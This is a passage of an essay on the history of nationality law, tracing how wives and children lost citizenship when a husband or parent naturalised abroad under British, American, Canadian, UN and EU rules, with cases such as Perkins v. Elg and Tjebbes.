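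The new section also gave a wife's silence different effects depending on how her husband's nationality changed. When a foreigner naturalised in Britain, subsection (5) left his wife's status alone unless she declared within twelve months that she wanted to become British. When a British man naturalised abroad and his new country naturalised his wife with him, she lost her British nationality unless she declared that she wanted to keep it. Parliament knew how to make a change of nationality depend on a wife's decision, but chose not to do so for British wives.

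### One couple under three laws

Suppose a British husband and wife, both white and born in Liverpool, are living there when he leaves for New York. She stays behind, and he later becomes an American citizen.

If a British husband naturalises in the United States in 1890, his wife in Liverpool ceases to be British at the same moment. American law generally makes her a citizen through him, so she is not stateless, but she is now an alien in Britain. She can still own property there, because the Naturalization Act 1870 gave aliens that right. She cannot prevent the change, and she can apply to become British again only if he dies.

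In 1920 the wife still becomes an American automatically, but British law now lets her keep her British nationality as well by declaring that she wishes to remain British. If nobody tells her about the declaration, she loses her British nationality, as the wife in 1890 did.

By 1935 American law no longer makes a wife a citizen through her husband, so she stays British without doing anything. Had he gone to a country that still naturalised wives with their husbands, she would have had to make a declaration within twelve months to stay British. Whether she has to act depends on the law of the country her husband chose, where she has never lived.

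Women who missed the chance to declare, or never had one, got their status back without having to apply under section 14 of the *British Nationality Act 1948*. The section covered women who had ceased to be British on marriage "or during the continuance thereof".

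## How did children lose their nationality when a parent naturalised abroad?

Suppose the couple from Liverpool have a six-year-old son, who stays in Britain with his mother when his father becomes an American in 1890. His mother loses her British nationality that day, but the boy keeps his, because the Naturalization Act 1870 set conditions for children that it did not set for wives.

### The two conditions of 1870

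Section 10(3) of the Act, in the text that Motley sent to Washington, set the rule for children. It applied when a British father, or a widowed British mother, became an alien under the Act. The child lost British nationality only if they had become resident in the parent's new country "during infancy", which legally meant under 21, and had also become naturalised there under that country's law.

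The residence condition protected children whose fathers had left them behind. The naturalisation condition prevented statelessness, because a child lost British nationality only when another state had accepted him as a national.

The child's wishes made no difference. A six-year-old lives where his parents take him, and the foreign legislature decided whether he became a citizen there with his father. The Act protected a child from losing his nationality while he still lived in Britain or before he acquired another nationality, but not if his father took him to live in a country that naturalised whole families.

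A child's best chance of becoming British again also depended on the father. If the father returned and obtained a certificate of readmission, a child who came to live with him in British territory before turning 21 became British again automatically. Otherwise the child had to apply as an adult, on the same terms as a widow.

### The 1914 Act

Section 12 of the *British Nationality and Status of Aliens Act 1914* dropped the residence condition, so a child could now lose British nationality without leaving Britain. When a British subject lost that status, "whether by declaration of alienage or otherwise", every minor child lost it too if another country naturalised the child at that point. A child still could not become stateless under the rule.

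How often that happened depended on foreign law. The American Act of 1907 made a foreign-born child a citizen through a parent's naturalisation only once the child began to live permanently in the United States. If the Liverpool father had naturalised there in 1920, his son at home would have stayed British. The son would have lost his nationality if his father had naturalised in a country that did not require the child to live there.

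Parliament made an exception for the children of a British widow who married a foreigner. She generally became an alien, but her children by her first husband stayed British wherever they lived. The section had no similar exception for a child whose father naturalised abroad and whose mother objected.

The 1914 Act gave the child a much better way to regain his nationality. Within one year of coming of age, he could become British again by declaring that he wished to. He did not have to live in Britain first, and no official could refuse him. But a boy who lost his nationality at six had to wait fifteen years for that one-year period, and the section did not require anyone to tell him about it.

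Parliament sensibly left the decision until the child was old enough to make it, but he lost his British nationality before then. Parliament could have let him stay British until he was old enough to choose. American officials had been following roughly that approach since the 1870s.

### *Perkins v. Elg*

Marie Elizabeth Elg was born in Brooklyn in October 1907 to Swedish parents. Her father had become an American citizen the year before. In 1911 her mother took her to Sweden, where she grew up. Her father followed in 1922 and never returned to the United States, and in 1934 he told an American consul that he had given up his citizenship voluntarily.

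Shortly before she turned 21, Elg asked a consul about returning to the United States, and he told her to apply for a passport once she was of age. Within eight months of turning 21, she obtained a passport issued on the instructions of the Secretary of State. In September 1929 she sailed for America, where officials admitted her as a citizen. In April 1935 the Department of Labor told her she was an alien in the country illegally and threatened to deport her. The State Department then refused her a new passport. She sued the heads of both departments and asked the courts to declare her a citizen.

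Her case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled for her in 1939. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes began with the fact that she was a citizen because she was born in New York. Sweden might also have made her a Swede when her parents resumed their old nationality, but a person can have two nationalities, so that alone did not end her American citizenship. She kept it unless a treaty, an Act of Congress or her own voluntary action had taken it away.

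Hughes found no voluntary action by Elg, because such action "cannot be attributed to an infant whose removal to another country is beyond ...", and because a minor cannot make a binding choice in any case. He held that a child in Elg's position has a right of election, which lets her choose, on coming of age, between the nationality of her birth and the one she acquired through her parents. A child who chose American citizenship had to return to the United States and take up the duties of citizenship.

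Hughes relied on a long series of earlier official rulings that had recognised the right, above all *Steinkauler's Case* of 1875. Steinkauler, a Prussian, had become an American in 1854, and his son was born in St. Louis the following year. Four years later he returned to Germany with the boy, and when the son was 20 the German government called him up for military service. The father asked the American legation to intervene, but would not promise that his son would ever return to the United States. Attorney General Edwards Pierrepont advised that the United States should not help the son while he was a minor living under German protection. But he wrote that no law allowed "his father or any other person" to deprive the son of his birthright, and that at 21 the son could choose between American and German nationality.

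The son therefore remained an American citizen through his childhood, although the American government would not act on his citizenship while he lived in Germany. Under the British Act of 1914, he would have been an alien until he made a declaration. The difference matters most to someone who does not know the rules, because a British child who did not make the declaration by the deadline remained an alien, whereas American officials needed a reason to treat a native-born citizen as having given up his citizenship.

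The first of the government's two main arguments against Elg relied on an 1869 treaty in which Sweden and the United States agreed to recognise the naturalisation of each other's emigrants. Hughes replied that the treaty was about people who had moved by choice and did not mention minor children, and that "rights of citizenship are not to be destroyed by an ambiguity."

Their second argument relied on section 2 of the Expatriation Act of 1907, which ended the citizenship of Americans who naturalised abroad. They said this covered Elg because Swedish law had naturalised her along with her parents. The Attorney General had accepted similar reasoning in 1932, in the case of Ingrid Tobiassen, a 20-year-old born in New York whose parents had taken her to Norway. He pointed out that Norway's law resembled American law, which also made foreign children citizens through their parents.

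That comparison is the most persuasive part of the government's case, because a country that naturalises other people's children has little ground to object when Norway or Sweden does the same. But the comparison shows only that the United States should accept that Elg had become Swedish, and she could be both Swedish and American. Hughes read section 2 as covering only voluntary expatriation, and refused to extend it to "a wholly involuntary and merely derivative naturalization".

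Hughes did not mention *Mackenzie v. Hare*, and strictly he did not need to, because Section 3 of the 1907 Act covered women who married foreigners, while nothing in the Act mentioned American-born children whose parents became foreigners. The two decisions are still hard to reconcile. In 1915 the Court treated Mackenzie's marriage as consent to losing her citizenship, but in 1939 it asked whether Elg herself had done anything to give hers up. Mackenzie would probably have won if the Court had asked the same question about her.

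Hughes said repeatedly that no treaty or statute had taken away Elg's right of election, but he did not say whether Congress could pass a statute that did.

### What Congress did next

In October of the following year, the U.S. Congress (1940) passed the Nationality Act. Under section 401(a), an American could lose his nationality "through the naturalization of a parent having legal custody". The loss took effect only when the child reached 23, and only if he had not become a permanent resident of the United States by then.

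In effect, this was the right of election with a fixed deadline. Elg, who returned before she was 22, would have met it. Because the rule depended on custody, it treated mothers and fathers alike. But it let a parent's act end a child's citizenship, although the same Act did not let most of the child's own acts do so. A 17-year-old could not lose his nationality by swearing allegiance to a foreign king or voting in a foreign election, because section 403(b) protected anyone under 18. He could still lose it if his mother or father naturalised abroad and he did not settle in America within a few years.

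Congress gave people who were already abroad and had acquired a foreign nationality through their parents two years to return. If they did not, the Act treated their absence as a decision to give up American citizenship and barred them from ever claiming it again. Justice McKenna had reasoned similarly about Mackenzie's marriage. Some people no doubt chose to stay abroad. Others may never have heard of the Act, and much of Europe was at war when the two years began in early 1941. In a decision published by the U.S. Department of Justice, officials applied the main rule, which required the person appealing to return before turning 23 or lose the citizenship acquired at birth.

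The new rule left out many children with two nationalities. *Mandoli v. Acheson*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1952, concerned a man born in the United States to Italian parents who had never naturalised. They took him to Italy as a baby. At about 15 he tried to return, but the consul in Palermo refused because he was too young to travel alone. He tried again in 1937 and 1944, and officials turned him down because he had served briefly in the Italian army. The lower courts held that he had lost his citizenship by staying in Italy after he came of age, and the appeal court thought *Elg* required this.

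The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Robert Jackson explained that Elg had acquired a second citizenship through her parents but "had not suffered a derivative expatriation". She had a right to return, but the 1907 Act did not require her to. He added that in 1940 Congress had considered requiring all such dual nationals to choose one nationality when they came of age, but had decided against it. Four justices dissented because Mandoli had sworn an oath to the King of Italy. The majority accepted the Attorney General's view that a conscript in Fascist Italy had no real choice about the oath.

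After 1940, a child like Mandoli, who was Italian from birth, could live abroad indefinitely without having to choose, but a child who became Italian at six because a parent naturalised had to settle in the United States by 23. In *Elg*, Hughes had said that it would not be sensible to preserve the right of election for children whose parents had always been foreigners and destroy it for those whose parents became foreigners later. The 1940 Act did not go that far, but it brought back a milder version of the distinction, based only on what a parent had done.

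Congress relaxed the rule in 1952 and abolished it in 1986, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Loss of Nationality* (2024). The 1952 Act moved the deadline to the child's twenty-fifth birthday, and gave people who had lost their nationality through a parent before 1948 one year to apply for admission as immigrants. In 1978 Congress repealed a separate section on children whose parents lost American nationality in other ways. The 1986 change removed parents from the naturalisation rule and applied to both past and future acts. Under current law, an American who naturalises abroad loses US nationality only if they applied after turning 18, voluntarily and with the intention of giving it up.

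Unlike the British rule, the deadlines let a child keep his nationality while growing up. But to avoid losing it later, he had to move to another continent, perhaps away from his whole family, while a British child could recover his nationality by signing a declaration. American officials could also prevent a person from returning, as they did with Mandoli, who had wanted to return for years. He was not subject to a deadline, but someone who was could have lost his citizenship because a consul turned him away.

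### The Lost Canadians

Canada began with a rule much like the British one and kept it until 1977. Its first citizenship statute, the *Canadian Citizenship Act*, came into force on 1 January 1947. Under section 16, a Canadian abroad who acquired another nationality "by any voluntary and formal act other than marriage" ceased to be Canadian. A wife no longer lost her citizenship because of her husband's nationality, but section 18 kept the old rule for children.

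When the "responsible parent" of a child under 21 lost Canadian citizenship by naturalising abroad or by renouncing it, the child lost it at the same time if the child already was, or then became, a citizen of another country. The responsible parent was the father, unless he was dead, a court had given the mother custody, or the child was born outside marriage and lived with her. A married mother who remained Canadian could not prevent her child's loss.

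As under the British Act of 1914, a child could lose his nationality without having left the country. The Canadian rule was stricter because the word "is" extended it to children who already had a second nationality, whereas the 1914 Act applied only if another country naturalised the child when his parent's nationality changed. A boy living in Toronto who had been Italian since birth could lose his Canadian citizenship when his father became an American, even if he did not become an American himself.

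The Act treated children more carefully when a parent had done something wrong than when a parent lawfully naturalised abroad. The government could revoke a naturalised Canadian's citizenship for fraud, treason or trading with the enemy in wartime, but under section 23 his children kept theirs unless the government specifically ordered otherwise. When a father lawfully became an American, his children lost their citizenship automatically, and no official had to consider their case.

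Don Chapman was one of these children. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, he was born in British Columbia and lost his citizenship at six, when his father moved the family to the United States and became an American citizen. His mother had not given up her Canadian citizenship, and Chapman learned only many years later that he had lost his. The rule was meant to keep a family's nationality together, but Chapman (2024) told a Senate committee in written evidence that his brother and sister had kept their citizenship because they were adopted.

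Like the British Act, the Canadian one allowed a child to resume citizenship by declaration within a year of turning 21. A minister could extend the time in special circumstances. But people who believed they were still citizens had no reason to make a declaration. *Reclaiming Citizenship for Canadians*, a 2007 report by the Canadian House of Commons' Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration, says that many did not make one. Chapman popularised the name Lost Canadians for people who had lost or never received citizenship under the old laws. The report found that they often discovered their position only when they applied for proof of citizenship. More people were finding out because tighter security at the American border had led to more passport applications.

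The usual estimate is that as many as 85,000 children lost their citizenship this way, and Chapman (2024) gives the same figure in a follow-up submission to the Senate committee. The figure seems to come from the demographer Barry Edmonston, who used census data to estimate that about 85,000 Lost Canadians were living in the United States (2007 testimony, openparliament.ca). The committee's report quotes a larger estimate from him, that 95,000 to 105,000 people born in Canada between 1947 and 1977 had moved to the United States with their parents and become Americans, and that perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 of them had since returned. Subtracting those who returned leaves 85,000 at both ends of the range.

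So 85,000 is probably the number who stayed in the United States, and too low a count of everyone the rule affected. It also leaves out children whose parents naturalised in other countries. But it could also be too high. Edmonston warned that census data lack detailed immigration histories, so they may not distinguish a child who became an American through a parent from one who applied as an adult and lost Canadian citizenship by his own act. The campaign's website, Lost Canadians, gives the total as "well over 100,000", which is possible, but it doesn't show a calculation.

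The website calls these people "Chattel Children" and describes the old law as treating wives and children as a father's property. The description reflects how little say the child had, but section 18 did not mention property, and by 1947 Canadian law no longer applied the rule to wives. Magali Castro-Gyr, one of the people the website describes, lost her citizenship through her father. She took the government to court with Chapman's help and regained her citizenship in a settlement.

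Section 18 remained in force until 14 February 1977, according to the summary of the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-428*, a proposal to help the people the section had affected. A new Citizenship Act took effect the next day and allowed dual citizenship, but did not restore citizenship to those who had already lost it. To get it back, they first had to live in Canada for a year as permanent residents. Parliament removed that requirement in 2005, but people still had to apply, and officials could refuse them. The restored citizenship was not backdated to the loss, so a child born in the meantime did not become Canadian.

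Wider amendments on 17 April 2009 gave or restored citizenship to most Lost Canadians, in cases going back to 1947, according to the Government of Canada's *Chronology* (2024). Further amendments in 2015 covered more people born before 1947 and their children born abroad. Chapman had lobbied ministers for years, and others had sued. He told The Canadian Encyclopedia that politicians took the problem seriously only after he began proving that some members of Parliament were not Canadian themselves.

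By the government's count, the two sets of amendments restored or granted citizenship to nearly 20,000 Lost Canadians of all groups. That is far below even the lowest estimate of how many children lost citizenship through a parent. Some of those children had probably died, others may have had no use for a Canadian passport, and some may still not know that they lost their citizenship or could regain it. The 2009 amendments also limited citizenship by descent to the first generation born abroad, which excluded many grandchildren of the people they helped. In December 2024 a bill to include more of those descendants was before Parliament.

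### One child under four laws

Suppose a six-year-old girl has only the nationality of the country where she was born. Her father naturalises in a country that gives its nationality to his minor children wherever they live. The table shows what happens if she was born British, American or Canadian, first if she moves with him and then if she stays at home with her mother.

| Law | She moves with him | She stays at home | Her position as an adult |
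|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1870 Act | Loses her nationality at six | Keeps it | If she lost it, she can apply after five years' residence or Crown service, but a minister may refuse |
| Britain, 1914 Act | Loses it at six | Loses it at six | Can declare before she turns 22 that she wants it back |
| United States, 1940 Act | Keeps it while growing up | Keeps it | If she lives abroad, she must settle in the United States before she turns 23 or lose it |
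| Canada, 1947 to 1977 | Loses it at six | Loses it at six | Can declare before she turns 22, or later if a minister agrees |

If her father's new country does not naturalise children, she keeps her nationality under all four laws. But if she also had her mother's foreign nationality from birth, Canada would take away her citizenship on the day her father naturalised, even if she had never left Canada. Britain and the United States would still let her keep the nationality of her birthplace, because his naturalisation gave her no new nationality.

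## Why did the law drop the rule for wives but keep it for some children?

The European Convention on Nationality of 1997 protects wives better than children. When a man changes his nationality, a state that has joined the treaty cannot automatically change his wife's, but in some circumstances it can take away his child's. A century earlier, most nationality laws treated wives and children much alike.

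The main reason for the difference is that a wife is an adult. Once women could vote and own property in their own right, governments found it hard to explain why a husband should choose his wife's nationality. A six-year-old cannot choose, so either somebody chooses for her or the choice waits until she grows up. States still disagree about which is better.

### The Cable Act of 1922

American women's citizenship became more valuable to them when they won the vote nationwide in 1920, as Lyon points out in the encyclopedia article *Cable Act*. In 1922, Congress repealed the rule that had stripped Ethel Mackenzie of her citizenship. Under the new law, the *Cable Act* (1922), a woman who married a foreigner generally stayed an American unless she formally renounced her citizenship in court.

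The Act also repealed the 1855 rule, so a foreign woman no longer became an American by marrying one. She had to apply for naturalisation herself, but she needed only one year's residence instead of five.

This second change made things harder for some women who had already lost their citizenship. Mackenzie had become an American again when her husband naturalised, but after 1922 a husband's naturalisation no longer made his wife a citizen. Hacker gives the example of Bertha Haak, who was born in Bayside, New York, and became a British subject by marrying an Englishman. He naturalised in September 1923, and she had to wait another two years to become an American by her own application. Hacker describes her as British in the meantime, but under the British Act of 1914, a wife lost her British nationality when her husband became an American unless she made a declaration to keep it. If Haak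 did not know about the declaration, she was probably stateless for those two years.

The most serious gap in the Cable Act was that a woman still lost her citizenship if she married "an alien ineligible to citizenship", which in practice meant almost any immigrant from Asia. In the same year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ozawa v. United States* that Japanese immigrants could not naturalise because they were not white. Section 5 also barred a woman from naturalising while she was married to an ineligible man.

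If the husband died, a white widow could apply to become a citizen again, but a Californian widow of Japanese descent apparently could not, because the Act offered naturalisation only to women who were themselves "eligible to citizenship." She had been a citizen by birth, so the racial bar had not affected her until her marriage made her an alien.

The fear of disputes with other countries, which the Supreme Court had relied on in 1915, does not explain the racial exception. In 1923, five years after the war with Germany, an American woman could marry a German and keep her citizenship, but she lost it if she married a Japanese farmer who had lived in California for twenty years.

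The Act also kept a special rule for wives who lived abroad. If a woman lived for two continuous years in her husband's country, or for five years anywhere outside the United States, officials presumed that she had given up her citizenship. Congress took this presumption from the 1907 rule for naturalised citizens, who could rebut it with evidence. It was fairer than the old marriage rule because it depended partly on where the woman lived. But an American-born man with a foreign wife could live abroad for the rest of his life without facing this presumption.

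Women who had already lost their citizenship still had to naturalise to get it back, and from 1924 those living abroad also faced immigration quotas. Hacker explains that such a woman had to return under the quota for her husband's country, and could not get a visa if that year's quota was full. American men who had lost their citizenship by swearing allegiance to another country during the First World War only had to file an oath to get it back.

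Congress amended the Act in stages between 1930 and 1940. Much of the pressure to end the racial exception came from Nisei women, the American-born daughters of Japanese immigrants. One of them, Suma Sugi, lobbied Congress. According to Lyon, a 1931 amendment let Nisei women marry immigrants from Japan without losing their citizenship. Hacker says the bills introduced that year also dealt with the rules on living abroad.

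From 1936, a woman whose marriage had ended could regain her citizenship by applying and taking an oath. In 1940 Congress extended this to women who were still married, but only if they had lived in the United States continuously since the wedding. So women who had followed their husbands abroad could not use the simplest procedure, even though some of them had lost the right to come home as well as the vote.

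### What the Supreme Court left of *Mackenzie v. Hare*

These reforms left in place the Court's reasoning in *Mackenzie v. Hare* that Congress could treat a voluntary act as a surrender of citizenship even if the person did not want to surrender it. The Court abandoned that reasoning in two later cases.

In *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967), which concerned a naturalised American who had voted in an Israeli election, the Court held by five votes to four that Congress cannot take away a person's citizenship unless he voluntarily gives it up. This left open whether some acts amount to giving it up whatever the person intends. *Vance v. Terrazas* (1980) largely settled that question by requiring the government to prove that the citizen intended to give up his citizenship, not just that he voluntarily did something Congress had listed.

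Mackenzie would have won under this test, because nobody could have proved that she meant to stop being an American. The later Court kept Justice McKenna's concession that a change of citizenship needs the citizen's consent, but dropped his view that a voluntary act such as marrying was enough to show that consent.

### From preventing statelessness to independent nationality

The early treaties on wives had the more limited aim of preventing statelessness. The Hague Convention of 1930 let states keep taking away a woman's nationality when she married a foreigner or her husband changed his, as long as she did not become stateless. De Groot and Vink describe this kind of rule as partly a response to the growth of statelessness after the revolutions of 1918.

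By then some countries had gone further. In the 1920s the Soviet Union, Bulgaria and France provided that marriage would not affect a woman's nationality. Others, including Belgium in 1926 and Luxembourg in 1934, let a wife keep her nationality by making a declaration. In 1933 a conference of American states at Montevideo adopted a convention that ruled out distinctions based on sex in nationality law. Its promise was much broader than the one made at The Hague, but it applied only within the Americas.

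After the Second World War, the UN Commission on the Status of Women began drafting a worldwide treaty. Its first text covered "married persons" and treated husbands and wives alike. According to the UN General Assembly's *Draft Convention on the Nationality of Married Women* (1955), a committee report on the negotiations, governments' comments showed that this text would not be generally acceptable. The Commission therefore wrote a narrower one, mainly to stop wives from automatically losing or acquiring a nationality.

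Fifteen governments commented on the narrower text, and the United Nations' *Comments of Governments on the Text of the Draft Convention* (1955) shows how much their laws still differed. Canada had already adopted the proposed rules. Greece still gave a wife her husband's nationality and warned that changing its law would take a long time. In Haiti a foreign woman became Haitian by marrying a Haitian, but a husband's later change of nationality did not affect his wife. The Philippines took away a Filipino woman's nationality if she acquired her husband's. It also made a foreign wife a Filipino if she "might herself be lawfully naturalized", a phrase almost identical to one in the American Act of 1855.

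The draft treaty provided that a husband's naturalisation abroad would not prevent his wife from keeping her nationality. Belgium supported the treaty but feared that a state might read this wording as permission to take her nationality away unless she applied to keep it.

The Netherlands later proposed an amendment that would have allowed that. A state would have complied with the treaty if it let the wife keep her nationality by giving notice, which was close to the system in the British Act of 1933. The committee rejected the amendment by 17 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. Only Britain and New Zealand voted with the Netherlands.

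The vote decided whether a wife who did nothing would keep her nationality. She would under the text that the committee retained, but under the Dutch proposal she could have lost it without ever hearing of the rule, as many British wives had. The 30 abstentions suggest, however, that many governments had no strong view or did not want to take sides.

Delegates who disliked the draft argued that it put the equality of husband and wife above the unity of the family. They thought a wife and her family both benefited when she automatically received her husband's nationality. Supporters replied that a family could be united without sharing a nationality, and that a law could not change a woman's feelings about her country. They also argued that letting a wife choose her husband's nationality did more for family unity than imposing it on her. This last reply is the most convincing, because a couple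 who wanted a single nationality could still have one.

The first worldwide treaty to make a wife's nationality independent of her husband's did not cover the nationality of their children. Some delegates wanted it to, but most preferred to leave that for later so that the treaty would be simple enough for many states to accept.

The committee approved the main articles by 35 votes to 3, with Afghanistan, Turkey and the United States voting against. American law had mostly protected wives for more than thirty years, but the United States had argued that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, should deal with nationality as a whole. The Commission had already declined to draft a separate treaty on married women and was unlikely to take up the wider subject soon.

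The United Nations' *Convention on the Nationality of Married Women* (1957) came into force in August 1958. Under Article 1, neither marriage, nor its dissolution, nor a husband's change of nationality "shall automatically affect the nationality of the wife." Article 2 lets a wife keep her nationality if her husband renounces his or acquires another. Britain wanted states to be able to opt out of these two articles, but the final text does not allow it. Article 3 gives foreign wives, but not foreign husbands, privileged naturalisation.

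The United Nations lists 75 parties to the convention, and the United States is not among them. Britain, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined and later withdrew, probably because of Article 3 rather than to bring back the old rule. Article 3 favours wives over husbands, which some delegates called discriminatory in 1955, and it became harder to reconcile with equal treatment as more countries applied the same rules to both.

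Article 9 of the UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women deals with the problem more fully, giving women the same rights as men to acquire, change and keep a nationality, and equal rights over their children's nationality. If a woman marries a foreigner or her husband changes nationality, the state may not automatically change her nationality, make her stateless or force his nationality on her as a result. According to Harrington, the committee that monitors the convention regards reservations to Article 9 as contrary to the treaty's purpose, because so many other rights depend on nationality.

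GLOBALCIT's *The Global State of Citizenship 2025* (2025), a survey by a research network on citizenship law, finds that 50 of 191 states still have nationality rules that discriminate by sex or sexual orientation. Most of the rules it describes concern a woman's ability to pass on her nationality. Harrington counts 24 countries that do not let mothers give their nationality to their children at birth on the same terms as fathers. Neither figure measures how many states still take away a wife's own nationality. Some evidently do, since a United Nations report on women and statelessness treats loss on marriage or divorce as a current problem.

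### What the treaties allow states to do to children

No treaty gives children the protection that wives received in 1957. Article 6 of the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness only stops a parent's loss of nationality from leaving the child stateless. The article treats spouses the same way, but states that had joined the 1957 convention could no longer let a husband's loss of nationality automatically end his wife's.

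The European Convention on Nationality of 1997 sets stricter limits. Under Article 7(2), a child does not lose a nationality if one parent keeps it. A state also may not extend the loss to a child when the parent lost the nationality for voluntarily serving in a foreign army or for seriously harming the state's vital interests. In other cases, the child can lose the nationality only if they have another one.

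According to De Groot and Vink, the exceptions for military service and harmful conduct exist because the loss of nationality in those cases punishes the parent, and a child should not share the punishment. When a parent settles permanently abroad or naturalises there, the state infers that the parent's connection with the country has ended, and the treaty lets it infer the same about the child.

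That conclusion is reasonable for a baby who moved abroad with both parents. It is much weaker for a sixteen-year-old who stayed behind with grandparents to finish school, yet Article 7(2) does not require the child to have left the country.

The treaty also does not specify what happens to a child whose parent renounces a nationality. When the Netherlands ratified the treaty, it declared that it would read Article 7(2) as covering renunciation too. A 2018 research note by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *Conditions and procedures relating to involuntary loss of nationality*, lists twelve of the sixteen countries it examined as having ratified the treaty. France, Italy and Latvia had only signed it.

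### How many European countries still extend the loss

In their 2014 survey of the 28 countries then in the European Union, De Groot and Vink name nine that did not extend a parent's loss of nationality to the children: Estonia, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom. Their table adds the Czech Republic, which dropped its rule in 2014.

Elsewhere the rules varied. In Croatia, Luxembourg, Poland, Romania and Slovakia, a child could lose nationality in this way only if a parent gave it up by a formal declaration or application. Romania required the child's consent from the age of 14, and Poland from 16. In Austria, a child lost nationality if a parent naturalised abroad and the child also acquired the new nationality, unless the other parent remained Austrian.

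The Netherlands had the widest rule. A child could lose Dutch nationality because a parent acquired another nationality, renounced the Dutch one, lived abroad too long or had obtained Dutch nationality by fraud. The child kept Dutch nationality if the other parent was still Dutch, and in some other cases. De Groot and Vink criticise Dutch and Austrian law for extending the loss to children even when the parent had no parental authority over them.

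The survey may make the countries without such a rule look more protective than they are, because some of them may let parents renounce a nationality on their child's behalf. The child then loses it through a separate application instead of automatically when the parent does, but the parent still decides.

Adjusted for Britain's departure from the EU and a change in Czech law, the 2014 survey implies that nine of the present 27 members do not extend the loss. This figure is rough because the other countries have kept changing their laws. Dzankic, Mantha-Hollands and Bauböck (2020), in *Acquisition and loss of citizenship in 27 Member States*, count 105 amendments from 2014 through 2019, though many were procedural.

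One reform meant for adults also benefited children. Until September 2015, Danes who naturalised in another country lost their Danish nationality, and their minor children could lose it with them. Denmark then began to allow dual nationality, so parents who naturalised abroad stayed Danish and their children no longer lost their nationality with them. The same has probably happened in many other countries. According to GLOBALCIT, more than 90 per cent of countries restricted dual citizenship in some way in 1960, whereas half fully accepted it by 2024.

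The CJEU note of 2018 found that Germany and Latvia let children keep their nationality when their parents lost theirs by acquiring another. In Denmark and Sweden, people born abroad can lose their nationality at 22 if they have never lived in the country or shown any real connection with it. Their children lose it too, unless the other parent is a national or the child would become stateless. The note contradicts itself on Slovakia. One paragraph says that children lose their nationality when their parents do, and the next says that they keep it if the parents lost theirs through dual nationality.

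IMI Daily's *How to Stop Your Children From Losing Citizenships They Were Born With* describes a rule in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. A Swiss person born abroad with a second nationality loses Swiss citizenship at 25 unless someone has notified the Swiss authorities of the birth or the person has declared a wish to remain Swiss. Any children lose it at the same time, so a baby can stop being Swiss because a grandparent did not report the parent's birth and the parent did not make the declaration.

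For other countries, the *GLOBALCIT Citizenship Law Dataset* (Vink, van der Baaren and colleagues, 2025) covers the law on fifteen ways of losing citizenship in 191 states for each year from 2020 to 2024.

### *Tjebbes* and the child's best interests

The Dutch rule reached the EU's highest court in *Tjebbes*. Under Dutch law, an adult with a second nationality lost Dutch nationality after living outside both the Netherlands and the EU for ten years without a break. Getting a Dutch passport, identity card or certificate of nationality restarted the ten years. When an adult lost Dutch nationality this way, their minor children lost it too, with some exceptions.

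Several people went to court after the Dutch authorities refused to give them passports. According to *Tjebbes in Wonderland*, one of them, the daughter of a woman named Koopman, had lost her Dutch nationality as a child because her mother had lived abroad too long.

The Dutch Council of State, which had to decide the cases, had few doubts about the rule for adults but was less sure about the rule for children. An adult could keep Dutch nationality by renewing a passport in time, but a child had little influence over whether this happened, and the ways of restarting the ten years did not count as exceptions for minors. According to Melbourne Law School's case summary, *M.G. Tjebbes and Others v. Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, the minister argued that a general law could itself be proportionate. The Council of State asked the EU court whether he was right, which would mean that officials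 did not need to consider each person's situation.

The CJEU (2019) ruled that a state may take away nationality automatically, but that its authorities must be able to examine how the loss affects the individual. If the effect is disproportionate, they must be able to restore the nationality as if the person had never lost it. In a child's case, they must also consider whether the loss goes against the child's best interests.

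The Court accepted that the Netherlands could legitimately want a family to share one nationality. Vlieks explains in a commentary that it also allowed the state to treat a child as lacking a genuine connection with the country because a parent lacked one. The ruling therefore left the Dutch rule in place but required the authorities to examine the rule's effect on each child.

This review would have been a great improvement on the Canadian law that made a six-year-old an alien without any official considering his case. But it applies only when a person loses EU citizenship along with a nationality, so it does not cover a Dutch child who is also French. Officials consider only the consequences that matter under EU law, such as losing the right to live in other member states. The review also comes after the loss, when somebody applies for a passport or another document that proves nationality.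 A young child will not apply for one, so the review may depend on the parent whose absence caused the loss.

Dzankic and colleagues report that by early 2020 no member state had changed its legislation as a direct result of the judgment, although Danish and Dutch officials were taking proportionality into account in practice. They recommend that states consider replacing automatic loss with a procedure in which officials look at a person's family, work and other circumstances before withdrawing nationality. That would deal with the problem of timing, because a child would remain a national until officials had considered the case.

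### Reasons for extending a parent's loss to a child

Governments that extend a parent's loss of nationality to the child give two main reasons, family unity and the lack of a real connection with the country. A shared nationality has some practical value for a family, because it gives parents and children the right to live in the same country and allows one government to protect them all abroad. But delegates at the UN rejected a similar argument about wives in 1955, concluding that a family could be united without sharing a nationality. If a husband and wife can live together with different nationalities, it is not obvious why their child must have the father's.

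Taking away the child's old nationality is also unnecessary for this purpose, because a child who becomes Canadian with her parents shares their new nationality whether or not she keeps the old one. The loss helps the family only if having two nationalities is itself harmful, and fewer governments now believe that it is.

The argument about a lack of real connection is stronger. In *Nottebohm* (1955), the International Court of Justice described nationality as a legal bond based on "a social fact of attachment." Most countries give nationality to the children of their nationals born abroad, often without any limit. Where there is no limit, a family can pass on a nationality for generations after the last member to live in the country has died. Sweden has its rule on loss at 22 largely to prevent this. De Groot and Vink are sympathetic, and they find it remarkable that several EU countries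 let people pass on their nationality indefinitely.

They also point out that a country can deal with the problem another way, by stopping parents from passing on its nationality after one or two generations born abroad. Such a limit can exclude people with close ties to the country, as Canada's 2009 limit did. But it does not take anything from a child who is already a national and may have built a life on that assumption.

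The connection argument supports ending a person's nationality when that person has no real tie to the country, but a parent's naturalisation is only indirect evidence about the child's ties. The parent may have moved abroad alone, or the child may be old enough to have ties of her own.

Another argument for extending the loss is that parents already make most of the important decisions in a child's life, including where she lives, where she goes to school and often which nationality she acquires. It would be odd to let them choose a new nationality for her but never let them give up an old one. De Groot and Vink leave open how much power parents should have, but they mention that many legal systems restrict what parents can do in a child's name. Parents often cannot make a will for a child or freely sell land that she owns. Losing a nationality can matter more than losing land, and under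 most of these rules a child can lose hers without her parent deciding that she should.

### Six conditions for a law that extends the loss

De Groot and Vink set out six minimum conditions for any EU country that wants to extend a parent's loss of nationality to a child:

- The child must never become stateless.
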